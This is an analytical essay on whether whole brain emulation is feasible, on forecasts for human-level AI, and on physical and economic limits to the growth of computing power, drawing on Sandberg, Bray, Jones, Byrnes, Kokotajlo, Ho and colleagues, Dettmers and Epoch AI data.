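Some physical systems have such levels even though no one designed them. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that events at the small scale are so much smaller or faster than those at the large scale that their details can be ignored. Physicists can predict how patterns of light in a laser grow and decay without following individual atoms. But in a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so an accurate prediction has to include the small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, and they accept that proof of its absence would show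 whole brain emulation to be infeasible.

Jones's own essay contains two examples of scale separation in the brain. The standard equations for the pulse in an axon describe total currents across the membrane rather than single proteins. And when he explains how to simulate a protein, he represents its collisions with the surrounding water by a random term in an equation. This removes nearly all the molecules in the calculation above, even though nobody designed water to allow it. The dispute is therefore about how many more simplifications of this kind a modeller can make before the simulation no longer preserves the person.

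In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson argues that evolution does design things, and that it uses modules and abstraction because they work. He argues that anything that processes signals must protect them from irrelevant physical detail to work reliably, so only a few of a neuron's physical properties should matter to the rest of the brain. He adds that Jones's reasoning would apply equally to bones, lungs and ears, yet 200,000 people hear through artificial ears that no one modelled molecule by molecule.

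The artificial ear is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. It sends a crude signal into the auditory nerve and relies on a living brain to learn what the signal means, so it shows that engineers can replace an input. An upload would have to preserve memories, which is harder. Hanson's side has a better argument in a fact that Bray emphasises, which is that cells replace their molecules. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, while some memories last a lifetime. A memory must therefore depend on something that survives this replacement, such as the typical amounts of the molecules or the size and shape of the synapse, rather than on the exact state of every molecule. That something could still be chemical, and a scan that recorded only the wiring might miss it.

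The best evidence for Jones's side is Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, which used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell tones apart. The program tested configurations on a real programmable chip and bred new ones from the best. The final circuit occupied a ten-by-ten block of cells. Some of these cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held at a constant value. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects that do not appear in its logic diagram, even though the chip was designed to be used as a digital device.

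A circuit can depend on the quirks of one chip if nobody ever tests it on another. But the same genes have to build working brains in many different bodies and keep them working through fevers and hunger, so natural selection favours designs in which small physical differences do not matter much. This doesn't guarantee such designs, or show how fine a level of physical detail a modeller must reach before the differences stop mattering.

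So the lack of a designer removes one reason to be confident that a usable higher-level description exists, but it doesn't rule one out. Scott Aaronson takes a similar view in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He defines a clean digital abstraction layer more loosely than Jones does, as an approximation that an observer could in principle make without destroying the system, that predicts the system's behaviour very accurately, and in which quantum effects appear only as noise with known statistics. A Geiger counter has such a layer, but Aaronson considers it an open question whether an animal brain does.

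Specialists guessed at how much detail an emulation needs at a 2007 workshop, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report. The workshop used a scale of eleven levels, from high-level mental functions down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of firing neurons to the concentrations of small molecules. Two thought an emulation might need the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first. Jones's requirement corresponds to level 10, the behaviour of single molecules. The poll is weak evidence, because people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to think it hopeless. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that experts are still divided over what an emulation requires. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), most people think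 that those who preserve brains for possible revival should keep as much molecular structure as they can, as a precaution.

Researchers who don't know which details of the brain matter will have to emulate too many, so the first upload could need far more computing power than later ones. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) uses the example of a Nintendo emulator, which reproduces the console's operations on bits and can ignore the quality of its silicon. A reader's comment under Jones's review of Hanson describes an emulator that takes the opposite approach. DICE reproduces the earliest video games transistor by transistor, and a 3 GHz processor could run Pong on it at only five to ten frames per second.

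### The argument from quantum randomness

Jones ends by speculating that uploading may be impossible even with unlimited computing power. Water molecules constantly jostle the proteins in a cell, and this jostling helps them change shape, so randomness is built into how cells process information. A program would normally imitate this with a random number generator, but Jones suggests that might not be enough.

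Uncharged molecules attract one another through van der Waals forces, which arise from quantum fluctuations in the electromagnetic field. Jones argues that these fluctuations account for the randomness in cells. He then cites Aaronson's speculation that some quantum states, which Aaronson calls "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe. Nobody could copy a freebit or even assign probabilities to what it will do. If freebits affect the forces between molecules in the brain, no simulation could predict a person's behaviour, even statistically.

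Jones is right to offer this conclusion "only very tentatively". Ordinary quantum noise would not block an upload, because it has known statistics that random numbers can reproduce. The upload would sometimes choose differently from the original, as the original might have done had the noise been different. Sandberg and Bostrom already allow for this in their definition of a successful emulation. The argument therefore depends entirely on whether freebits exist and matter in brains. Aaronson says he doesn't know that his view is correct, and he sees no evidence that the brain processes information non-classically.

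### Copying what a brain does and copying how it works

In his 2011 piece, Bray asked how far machines can perform the same mental functions as people and, separately, how closely their workings resemble those of a brain. He was optimistic about the first question. Machines still struggled with conversation and human-level vision, and he did not expect a robot to play good tennis soon, but he thought it rash to call any particular function permanently out of reach. He considered science to be in the dark ages on the second question, since he thought even "neural networks" resembled biology only superficially.

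Writing alongside Brooks and Hassabis a year later, Bray concluded that people who want ever more intelligent machines should use copper and silicon, while people who want to reproduce a human brain should look for other materials, perhaps components that resemble cells. He cited IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could cope with puns and cultural allusions, though its internal workings were not based on the brain. Neuroscientists still draw this distinction. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Thomas Naselaris describes AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

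Uploading requires copying the brain's mechanism in enough detail to preserve the person, while superintelligence requires only the function. Bray's argument about proteins, Jones's about molecules and the argument from quantum randomness all concern mechanism. As arguments about what is possible, they therefore apply only to uploading, unless superintelligence depends on copying a brain, as it does in Chalmers's argument from emulation. They apply only partly to Kurzweil's plan to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, because engineers who want the brain's methods may not need its molecules.

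The same arguments weaken forecasts more, because a date based on counting synapses loses its support if Bray and Jones are right. Human-level AI might then arrive later than forecast, or earlier if silicon can perform the same functions with much less computing.

Bray was optimistic about function except for awareness, which he thought nobody had any idea how to install in a machine. This matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as an upload, but much less to the prospect of superintelligence, because a machine could outperform people at intellectual tasks without being aware of anything.

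Of the three critics, only Loeb directly challenges the case for superintelligence. In 2015 he conceded that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and would probably make whole professions obsolete, but he denied that this put human intelligence within sight. Loeb (2023) gives a fuller account in *Remembrance of things perceived*. He writes that artificial networks had by then achieved "remarkable success" at recognising objects, interpreting speech and playing strategic games, all once considered distinctively human. He thought these abilities still did not amount to a five-year-old's skill at handling an unpredictable physical world. He says engineers may resent having the goalposts moved, but that this is necessary because scientists lack a theory of what a humanlike intelligence needs to compute.

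This argument is better than the one about astronomy because it concerns function. It gives a reason to distrust any predicted date for human-level AI, since nobody can say how far away an unspecified goal is, but a much weaker reason to think the goal is out of reach. Engineers built the systems Loeb praises without a complete theory of how people see or understand speech, and his own proposal doesn't seem to require one either. He suggests that networks could improve if engineers added functions of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps select which sensations get attention and which experiences are stored after a single exposure. That would mean adding mechanisms for attention and memory to an existing kind of program, without simulating the proteins in a synapse.

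## The view that AI does not have to copy the brain

One can agree with Bray and Jones about molecules and still expect human-level AI within decades, as does Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. In the comments under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would yield an upload with the original's personality. He suspects that too many circuits, especially in the brainstem, depend on partly analog signals or on glial cells. But he expects human-level AI to come before uploading.

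Bray's distinction between function and mechanism leaves open how much computing power a machine would need to perform the function using a different mechanism from the brain's. If it would need much less than a copied brain, computing power may not have to grow much further.

### What a task costs

In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) responded to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued from the brain's low power consumption that computers were about 120 years from matching it. Sandberg thought it a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. For example, a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour.

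People sort more slowly than computers because they use general-purpose thought, which runs several levels above the neural circuitry. They represent each item in a slow and redundant way, and each action takes seconds, while a computer works on a compact representation, close to its hardware. Sandberg has no doubt that someone could connect neurons into a circuit that sorted quickly.

Sorting a thousand items takes about 10,000 comparisons. On Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain that spends an hour sorting them performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations, or about 36 trillion for each comparison. This overstates the brain's inefficiency, because much of the brain is doing other things during that hour, but the brain's total computing power clearly does not indicate how much computation sorting requires.

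Sorting is a favourable example because programmers know an exact procedure for it. Nobody can write one for recognising a friend's face, which people do in a fraction of a second with circuits that evolved for the purpose. The brain may waste much less computation on tasks like that, and Moravec thought that most human intelligence was of this kind.

Sandberg does give examples closer to perception. By 2016 a neural network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, which takes a baby many months. Another program learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes from 1.6 billion snippets of text. No child gets anything like that much text, so the comparison favours the program. Sandberg adds that computers can directly perform some useful operations that brains can at best approximate. One is backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, which calculates how much each connection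 contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about speed in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person perceives in an instant must take no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many steps at once. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. A designer who can run a billion steps per second in sequence therefore has options that evolution never had. Yudkowsky is confident that a mind as powerful as a human one could run on fewer operations than the brain puts to use.

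That is a claim about the best possible design, and it could be true even if nobody ever finds one nearly as good. Sandberg is more cautious about efficiency. He calls the brain "merely a proof of existence", and thinks that other systems might do the same mental tasks far more or far less efficiently. In his view, emulation still makes sense for people who can't find another way to build AI, or who want to preserve a particular brain's individuality.

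### Learning rules and what they produce

A design that needs little computing power is no use if nobody can work out what it is, and neuroscientists struggle to explain even tiny circuits. Byrnes accepts this. His best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. Yet its function is simply to produce a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could do in one line of Python.

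He thinks that when a circuit does something useful, people can generally work out what it does and write a program that does the same, however complicated the biology. He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and making predictions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might survive because it helped in 500 situations that our ancestors met and hurt in 499 others. Such an instinct would have no simple description. He draws the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because people at least know which abilities they are trying to explain.

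In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes also proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful only through experience, like an artificial network whose connections begin with random strengths. This part includes the cortex and the cerebellum, but not the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth. If he is right, learning produced most of the complexity that neuroscientists find in an adult brain, and engineers need to recover only the brain's learning rules. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares recovering these rules to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, and understanding the adult brain to knowing how the trained network works. Any competent programmer can train such a network, but understanding how it works is still a research problem.

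Part of his evidence is that regions of the cortex with very different functions, such as vision and language, look broadly alike, as they might if they applied a similar learning method to different inputs. Like Kurzweil, he argues that the genome is too small to specify the cerebellum's exact wiring, but he uses this to support a specific claim about which parts of the brain learn.

Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. If those modules are in the cortex, engineers have more to recover than a learning rule. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's "remarkable synthesis", but its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals, which tell different parts of the cortex what to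 learn. If so, even a simple learning rule might need a complicated set of training signals. Byrnes would reply that engineers can copy some of the details from neuroscience and leave out others. For instance, people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum.

Byrnes's argument is about how hard a design is to discover, not how much computing power it needs. A simple learning rule could still take a lot of computing power to run, so his case for AI also needs an argument like Sandberg's.

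### Birds and aeroplanes

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, imagines a debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts that people will fly within a few years of building engines with as much power for their weight as bird muscle. A sceptic objects that birds flap their wings and may respond to tiny eddies in the air, and that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance. Much of this was true, but aeroplanes flew anyway. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures for historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight.

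He uses the story against people who infer from the brain's complexity that AI must be far off. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be as intelligent as a person, evolution would still have produced intricate human brains. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, and an animal that needed ten times as much experience to learn would be vulnerable to predators during a long childhood. Evolution therefore strongly favored small brains that learn quickly, even if they had to be complicated, whereas engineers can buy more chips.

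Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when that hypothesis is true than when it is false. Kokotajlo thinks the brain is about equally likely to be complicated, efficient and mysterious whether AI is easy or hard to build. Pointing out another thing that brains do and computers don't therefore changes the odds that AI is hard to build very little.

A critic can repair the argument by showing that AI needs the property in question and that engineers won't get it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo sketches one such argument. People learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do, and a system that runs a company can't make millions of expensive mistakes first. If decades of research haven't closed this gap and larger networks narrow it only slowly, AI capable of such work may be a long way off. He considers this a good argument, though it did not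 convince him. Bray and Jones do not try to show that AI needs a synapse's proteins. Loeb comes closer to meeting Kokotajlo's standard, since a humanlike intelligence plausibly needs skill at handling an unpredictable physical world.

Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo admits that it is weak evidence about when AI will arrive. Flight also had an unusually clear goal, because anyone could see whether a machine had left the ground. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, and that their machine had wings, unlike a blimp. Neural networks also borrow from the brain, so engineers may end up copying more of it than "AI does not have to copy the brain" suggests.

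### Giving up the date

Kokotajlo still uses the brain as a rough yardstick, since he compares brain-sized networks to engines that match bird muscle. Yudkowsky rejects the yardstick altogether. In an invented dialogue with Moravec, he says that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. He says "we know almost nothing" about how the computing needed varies with knowledge.

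His point fits into the formula for waiting times used earlier. Computing power C still doubles every T years, but R, the amount that AI would need with today's knowledge, replaces the brain's figure N, and better methods halve R every H years. The wait is then

log₂(R / C) ÷ (1/T + 1/H) years.

If R is a million times C, and T and H are both two years, the wait is 20 years, compared with 40 if methods never improve. The wait is also 40 years if methods keep improving but chips don't, so an end to hardware growth need not rule out AI. The formula needs an estimate of R to give a date, and Moravec and Kurzweil in effect used their figures for the brain. If Sandberg and Yudkowsky are right, R could be far above or below any such figure, which would weaken the extrapolators' forecasts at least as much as the critics' objections do.

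Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. The comparison goes a little too far, because more computation has often made AI systems more capable, whereas using more electricity for the same calculation does not. An estimate of the brain's computation therefore probably has some use.

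Byrnes is untroubled by the lack of a firm date. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he writes "Shrug" after saying that he expects superintelligent AI that works on brainlike principles in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less.

The best reply to this view is to ask why anyone should expect general intelligence at any given amount of computing power, once the brain no longer supplies the figure. Brains prove that living tissue can be intelligent on 20 watts, but not that chips can be intelligent at an affordable price. An affordable emulation would prove that, which is why Chalmers's argument relies on emulation. Someone who agrees with Jones that emulation is out of reach has to assume, without that proof, that a cheaper design exists and that people will find it.

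Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that estimates based on the brain can still limit the plausible dates for AI without picking one. Researchers can estimate what it would cost to train a network as large as a brain by brute trial and error. Once that is affordable, somebody may build AI in that way or in any cheaper way, so the estimate gives what his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* calls a "soft upper bound" on the date. Yudkowsky objects that the bound holds only if the expensive method would work at all. In 2021 he suspected that enlarging the networks of the day would stop bringing much improvement not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Models have since gone well past that level, but their training methods changed as well as their size, so this doesn't settle whether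 size alone would have been enough.

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task takes a person and checks whether an AI system can complete it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 that AI systems were completing tasks of several hours and had nearly reached a full day. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This method doesn't require an estimate of a neuron's computing power, but forecasters still have to decide what length of task is long enough. Alexander cites one team's guess that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it can complete tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months.

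## How much further computing power can grow

If an AI needs less computing power than a brain, computers don't have to improve as much to run it, but extrapolators still have to know how fast computing power will grow and where that growth will stop. "Computing power" can mean four different quantities, which rose together while transistors shrank at a regular pace but now grow at very different speeds.

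| Quantity | Recent or planned growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area of chip | 3.2 times from 2026 to 2038 (planned) | About 7 years |
| Operations per unit of energy | 30–40% a year | 2 to 2.7 years |
| Operations per second per dollar | 49% a year since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | 9 months |

Someone who watches transistor density will conclude that progress is nearly over, while someone who watches new data centres will see a boom.

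### Density, price and quantity

Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing methods with the large chipmakers, publishes a roadmap for chip density, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. (The "0.3nm" names a technology generation, and nothing on the chip will be that small.) Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors. The height of a cell multiplied by the spacing between transistor gates measures how tightly the cells pack. That product is 132 × 48 nanometres in 2026, and Imec plans 50 × 39 for 2038, which would be 3.2 times denser. Moore's law would give 64 times over the same twelve years. The gate spacing hardly changes after about 2030, and Imec expects later gains to depend on stacking transistors.

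TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, has similar plans. According to TrendForce (2026), its A14 process, due in 2028, will fit nearly 20% more logic into the same area than N2, which entered volume production in late 2025. At that pace, density doubles in about eleven years. TSMC (2026) expects the next version, in 2029, to save another 6% of area.

Smaller transistors may not be cheaper either. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, gave up on the law after championing it for more than forty years. His reason was that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than density. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, likewise write that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" during the industry's largest boom.

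Yet computing power per dollar is still rising. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by their total cost in constant dollars, and found that this ratio rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. By the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, where bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. In 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second, close to the 1.35 × 10^14 that Kurzweil's latest figure implies.

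The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from NVIDIA. A three-year period that ends just after such a switch makes growth look faster than it usually is. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the longer period since the early 2010s, which is a safer basis for a long forecast.

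Designers have found these gains in better chip layouts, in numbers with fewer bits (halving the bits roughly doubles the speed) and in the increases in transistor density that are still possible. They also put more silicon in each package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the largest area its machines can print in one exposure. For 2028 it plans packages 14 times that area, with about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory side by side. Larger packages make a machine faster without denser chips, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon.

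Total computing power has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at more than 15 million times the power of an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022.

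The difference between the price of computing and the total amount available matters for the argument about brains. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, equals about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second. If running a brain took 10^21 operations per second, a large enough budget could therefore already buy the computer, provided that 8-bit numbers were good enough and the program could keep the chips busy. A $1,000 computer would still be millions of times too slow. A company that wants one superintelligence can put its money into a single large computer, but a person who hopes to be uploaded cannot count on having one that costs $35 billion.

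### The energy cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A memory cell that might have held a one or a zero ends up in a single known state, so its entropy falls, and the entropy of its surroundings has to rise by at least as much. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs a one only when both inputs are ones, so after it outputs a zero, three different pairs of inputs could have produced that result.

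Chips use far more energy than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put one 16-bit operation at about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, some 50 million times the Landauer limit. (They print 4 × 10^-21 joules for the limit itself, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but the slip is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.)

Engineers can't close most of that gap. A transistor that held its bit with only the Landauer energy would keep flipping at random, so Ho and colleagues allow ten to a hundred times more energy for reliability. Even a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch in each operation, and real chips add a lot of control circuitry. Wires are a bigger problem, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length, and the energy per centimetre hardly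 falls when the transistors shrink. Better insulation might cut it by a factor of four at most.

Combining these energy requirements, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually perform 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as many as 2023 chips. This is a central guess, and their range for the transistors alone spans more than three orders of magnitude.

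A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, which doubles it every 2.4 years. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for leading chips, but also a growth rate of 40% a year, which would mean doubling every two years. At these rates, conventional chips would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. Reaching it through better manufacturing alone would take much longer. TSMC (2025) promises that A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, and at that pace efficiency would double about every six years.

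The ceiling also limits how far prices can fall, because computing uses electricity. An AI chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1,000 watts uses about $4,400 of electricity in five years, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If efficiency rose 200 times and chips became almost free, the full cost of an operation would fall by a factor of about 1,600, or nearly eleven doublings. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is seven doublings beyond what $1,000 buys today, which is within that limit. A brain that needs 10^21 operations per second is 23 doublings away, which exceeds it. Even at the ceiling, running it would take about 210 kilowatts, or $190,000 of electricity a year.

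Simulating a brain molecule by molecule, at 3 × 10^40 operations per second, would take 6 × 10^24 watts on the same chips, about a sixtieth of the Sun's output.

Reversible computing would change these calculations. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around the Landauer limit is to compute in such a way that the inputs can be reconstructed from the outputs. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its memory without erasing anything. Its circuits also have to move electric charge gradually and recover the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. These circuits lose less energy per operation when they run more slowly, so saving electricity means buying more hardware to do the same work. That isn't worthwhile while a chip costs about seven times as much as the electricity it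 will use. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible designs because they would require chipmakers to redesign their devices substantially, whereas Kurzweil's upper limit for a one-kilogram computer assumes that such designs will be built.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used Landauer's principle to estimate how much computing any civilisation could ever do. The expansion of the universe is speeding up and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The same acceleration gives empty space a lowest possible temperature, around 10^-30 kelvin, so the energy needed to erase a bit cannot fall to zero. Dividing the total energy by the minimum energy per bit gives about 10^120 bits. That is roughly 400 doublings, so at eighteen months per doubling, Moore's law would have to stop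 within 600 years.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's predicted dates for computers to match a brain require at most a few dozen more doublings, so this limit does not affect them.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of better chips

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argued that progress had, for practical purposes, already ended. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) His argument starts with the fact that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory as well as combine them. Smaller transistors make combining numbers more efficient, but fetching them becomes steeply less efficient with distance. For example, processors keep data in several caches built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they lie farther from the arithmetic circuits. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per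 second but could not supply it with data.

He is right about the physics. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from main memory takes about 33 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as using it. Programmers reduce this burden by reusing each number many times once it is on the chip. But on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* says its density has improved by less than 15% in the latest manufacturing processes, compared with the 50% to 100% that used to be normal.

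Dettmers claims that the performance of graphics chips per unit of cost "maxed out" around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features that they can add only once, including 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects the gains from arranging chips better in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

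Finally, he argued that each equal improvement in AI takes a multiple of the computing power that the previous one took. Better chips used to supply much of that increase at little extra cost. If they no longer do, costs must grow exponentially. He concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that the best training runs use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He added that existing models were trained on older hardware, so their quality doesn't reflect what the largest new clusters can produce. In January 2026 the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026),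 where Dettmers again stressed data movement and Fu stressed the performance that programmers leave unused.

The room for improvement that Fu describes is real but small compared with the growth at issue. Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, a little over two doublings, and nobody reaches 100%. People can also make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Chips are idle partly because they are waiting for data, so Fu's 20% partly reflects the problem that Dettmers describes.

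Price data contradict Dettmers's claim about 2018. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB200, which buyers began to receive in late 2024, offered 2.7 times as many bit-operations per second per dollar as the A100. Counting bit-operations removes the advantage of shorter numbers, so the gain must have come from something else. It amounts to a doubling about every three years, which is slower than the longer trend. Progress had been nearly flat for the eighteen months before mid-2024, so a check at that point might well have seemed to support Dettmers.

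Measured training speeds rose more than these peak speeds suggest. The measurements matter because he could object that peak speeds include the "useless FLOPS" he warned about, which go unused because memory cannot supply data fast enough. NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each GB300, the GB200's successor, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results on the GB200. Epoch AI's figures imply that the newer chip costs only about 13% more. Software improvements alone made the same GB300 system 1.5 times faster in six months. These are NVIDIA's own results on its own benchmark, using 256 chips. With 1,024 chips, it kept 98.5% of the speed per chip, but the largest training runs use far more.

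Even the record run is compatible with Fu's argument. A GB300 can perform roughly 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so the run used about a third of the chip's 8-bit capacity or a ninth of its 4-bit capacity.

Running finished models gives a similar result. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two chips on a model with 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, but its connection to memory is no faster. At one setting it produced 2.83 times as much text, mainly because the extra memory removed a constraint on the software. Memory was the bottleneck, as Dettmers says, which is why adding more helped so much. Across the whole stock of chips, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year,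 while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Dettmers's argument about precision was stronger. AI chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and those three halvings increased performance about eightfold. Epoch AI agrees that there is little or no room to reduce precision further, so future chips will have to improve in other ways. By October 2026 NVIDIA had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, whose specified speed in 8-bit arithmetic is more than three times the GB200's. Its effect on price-performance depends on what buyers pay.

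One of the two years that Dettmers allowed has now passed, and spending and computing both grew during it. He may still be right about the second year. But his list of one-off features is weaker evidence than he supposes, because the history of computing consists largely of such features. The 1970s engineers Moravec described also made one-time changes to their light source, voltages and insulation. A shortage of new features would support Dettmers, but so far he has shown one only for precision.

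### Money, electricity and memory

Total computing power has grown mostly because people spent more on it. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that spending on AI chips totaled $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, spending grew by a factor of five, while the computing power that an average dollar bought grew by a factor of 2.3.

Exponential growth in spending on computing will end sooner than exponential progress in engineering. In 2025 spending grew by a factor of about 1.6. If it kept growing at that rate, chips alone would cost $20 trillion a year by the mid-2030s, about a sixth of the world economy's current annual output. Some buyers' spending is growing faster than the market. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

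Electricity supply sets a limit about as far off. Chips' computing power per watt and per dollar have grown at roughly the same rate, so each dollar of chips still draws about as many watts as before, and power demand grows with spending. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025. If AI's power use started at 30 gigawatts and grew 1.6 times a year, in about ten years it would equal the world's current electricity generation. The power needs of the largest single machines have grown even faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading supercomputers doubled every year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year. The leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware. If these trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost around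 $200 billion and draw roughly ten gigawatts.

Builders might sustain this growth until 2030, since a few companies already spend on the scale required, but they cannot sustain it for decades. Once spending and power use grow no faster than the economy, total computing can grow only about as fast as chips improve, which is 30% to 50% a year at present rates instead of 150%.

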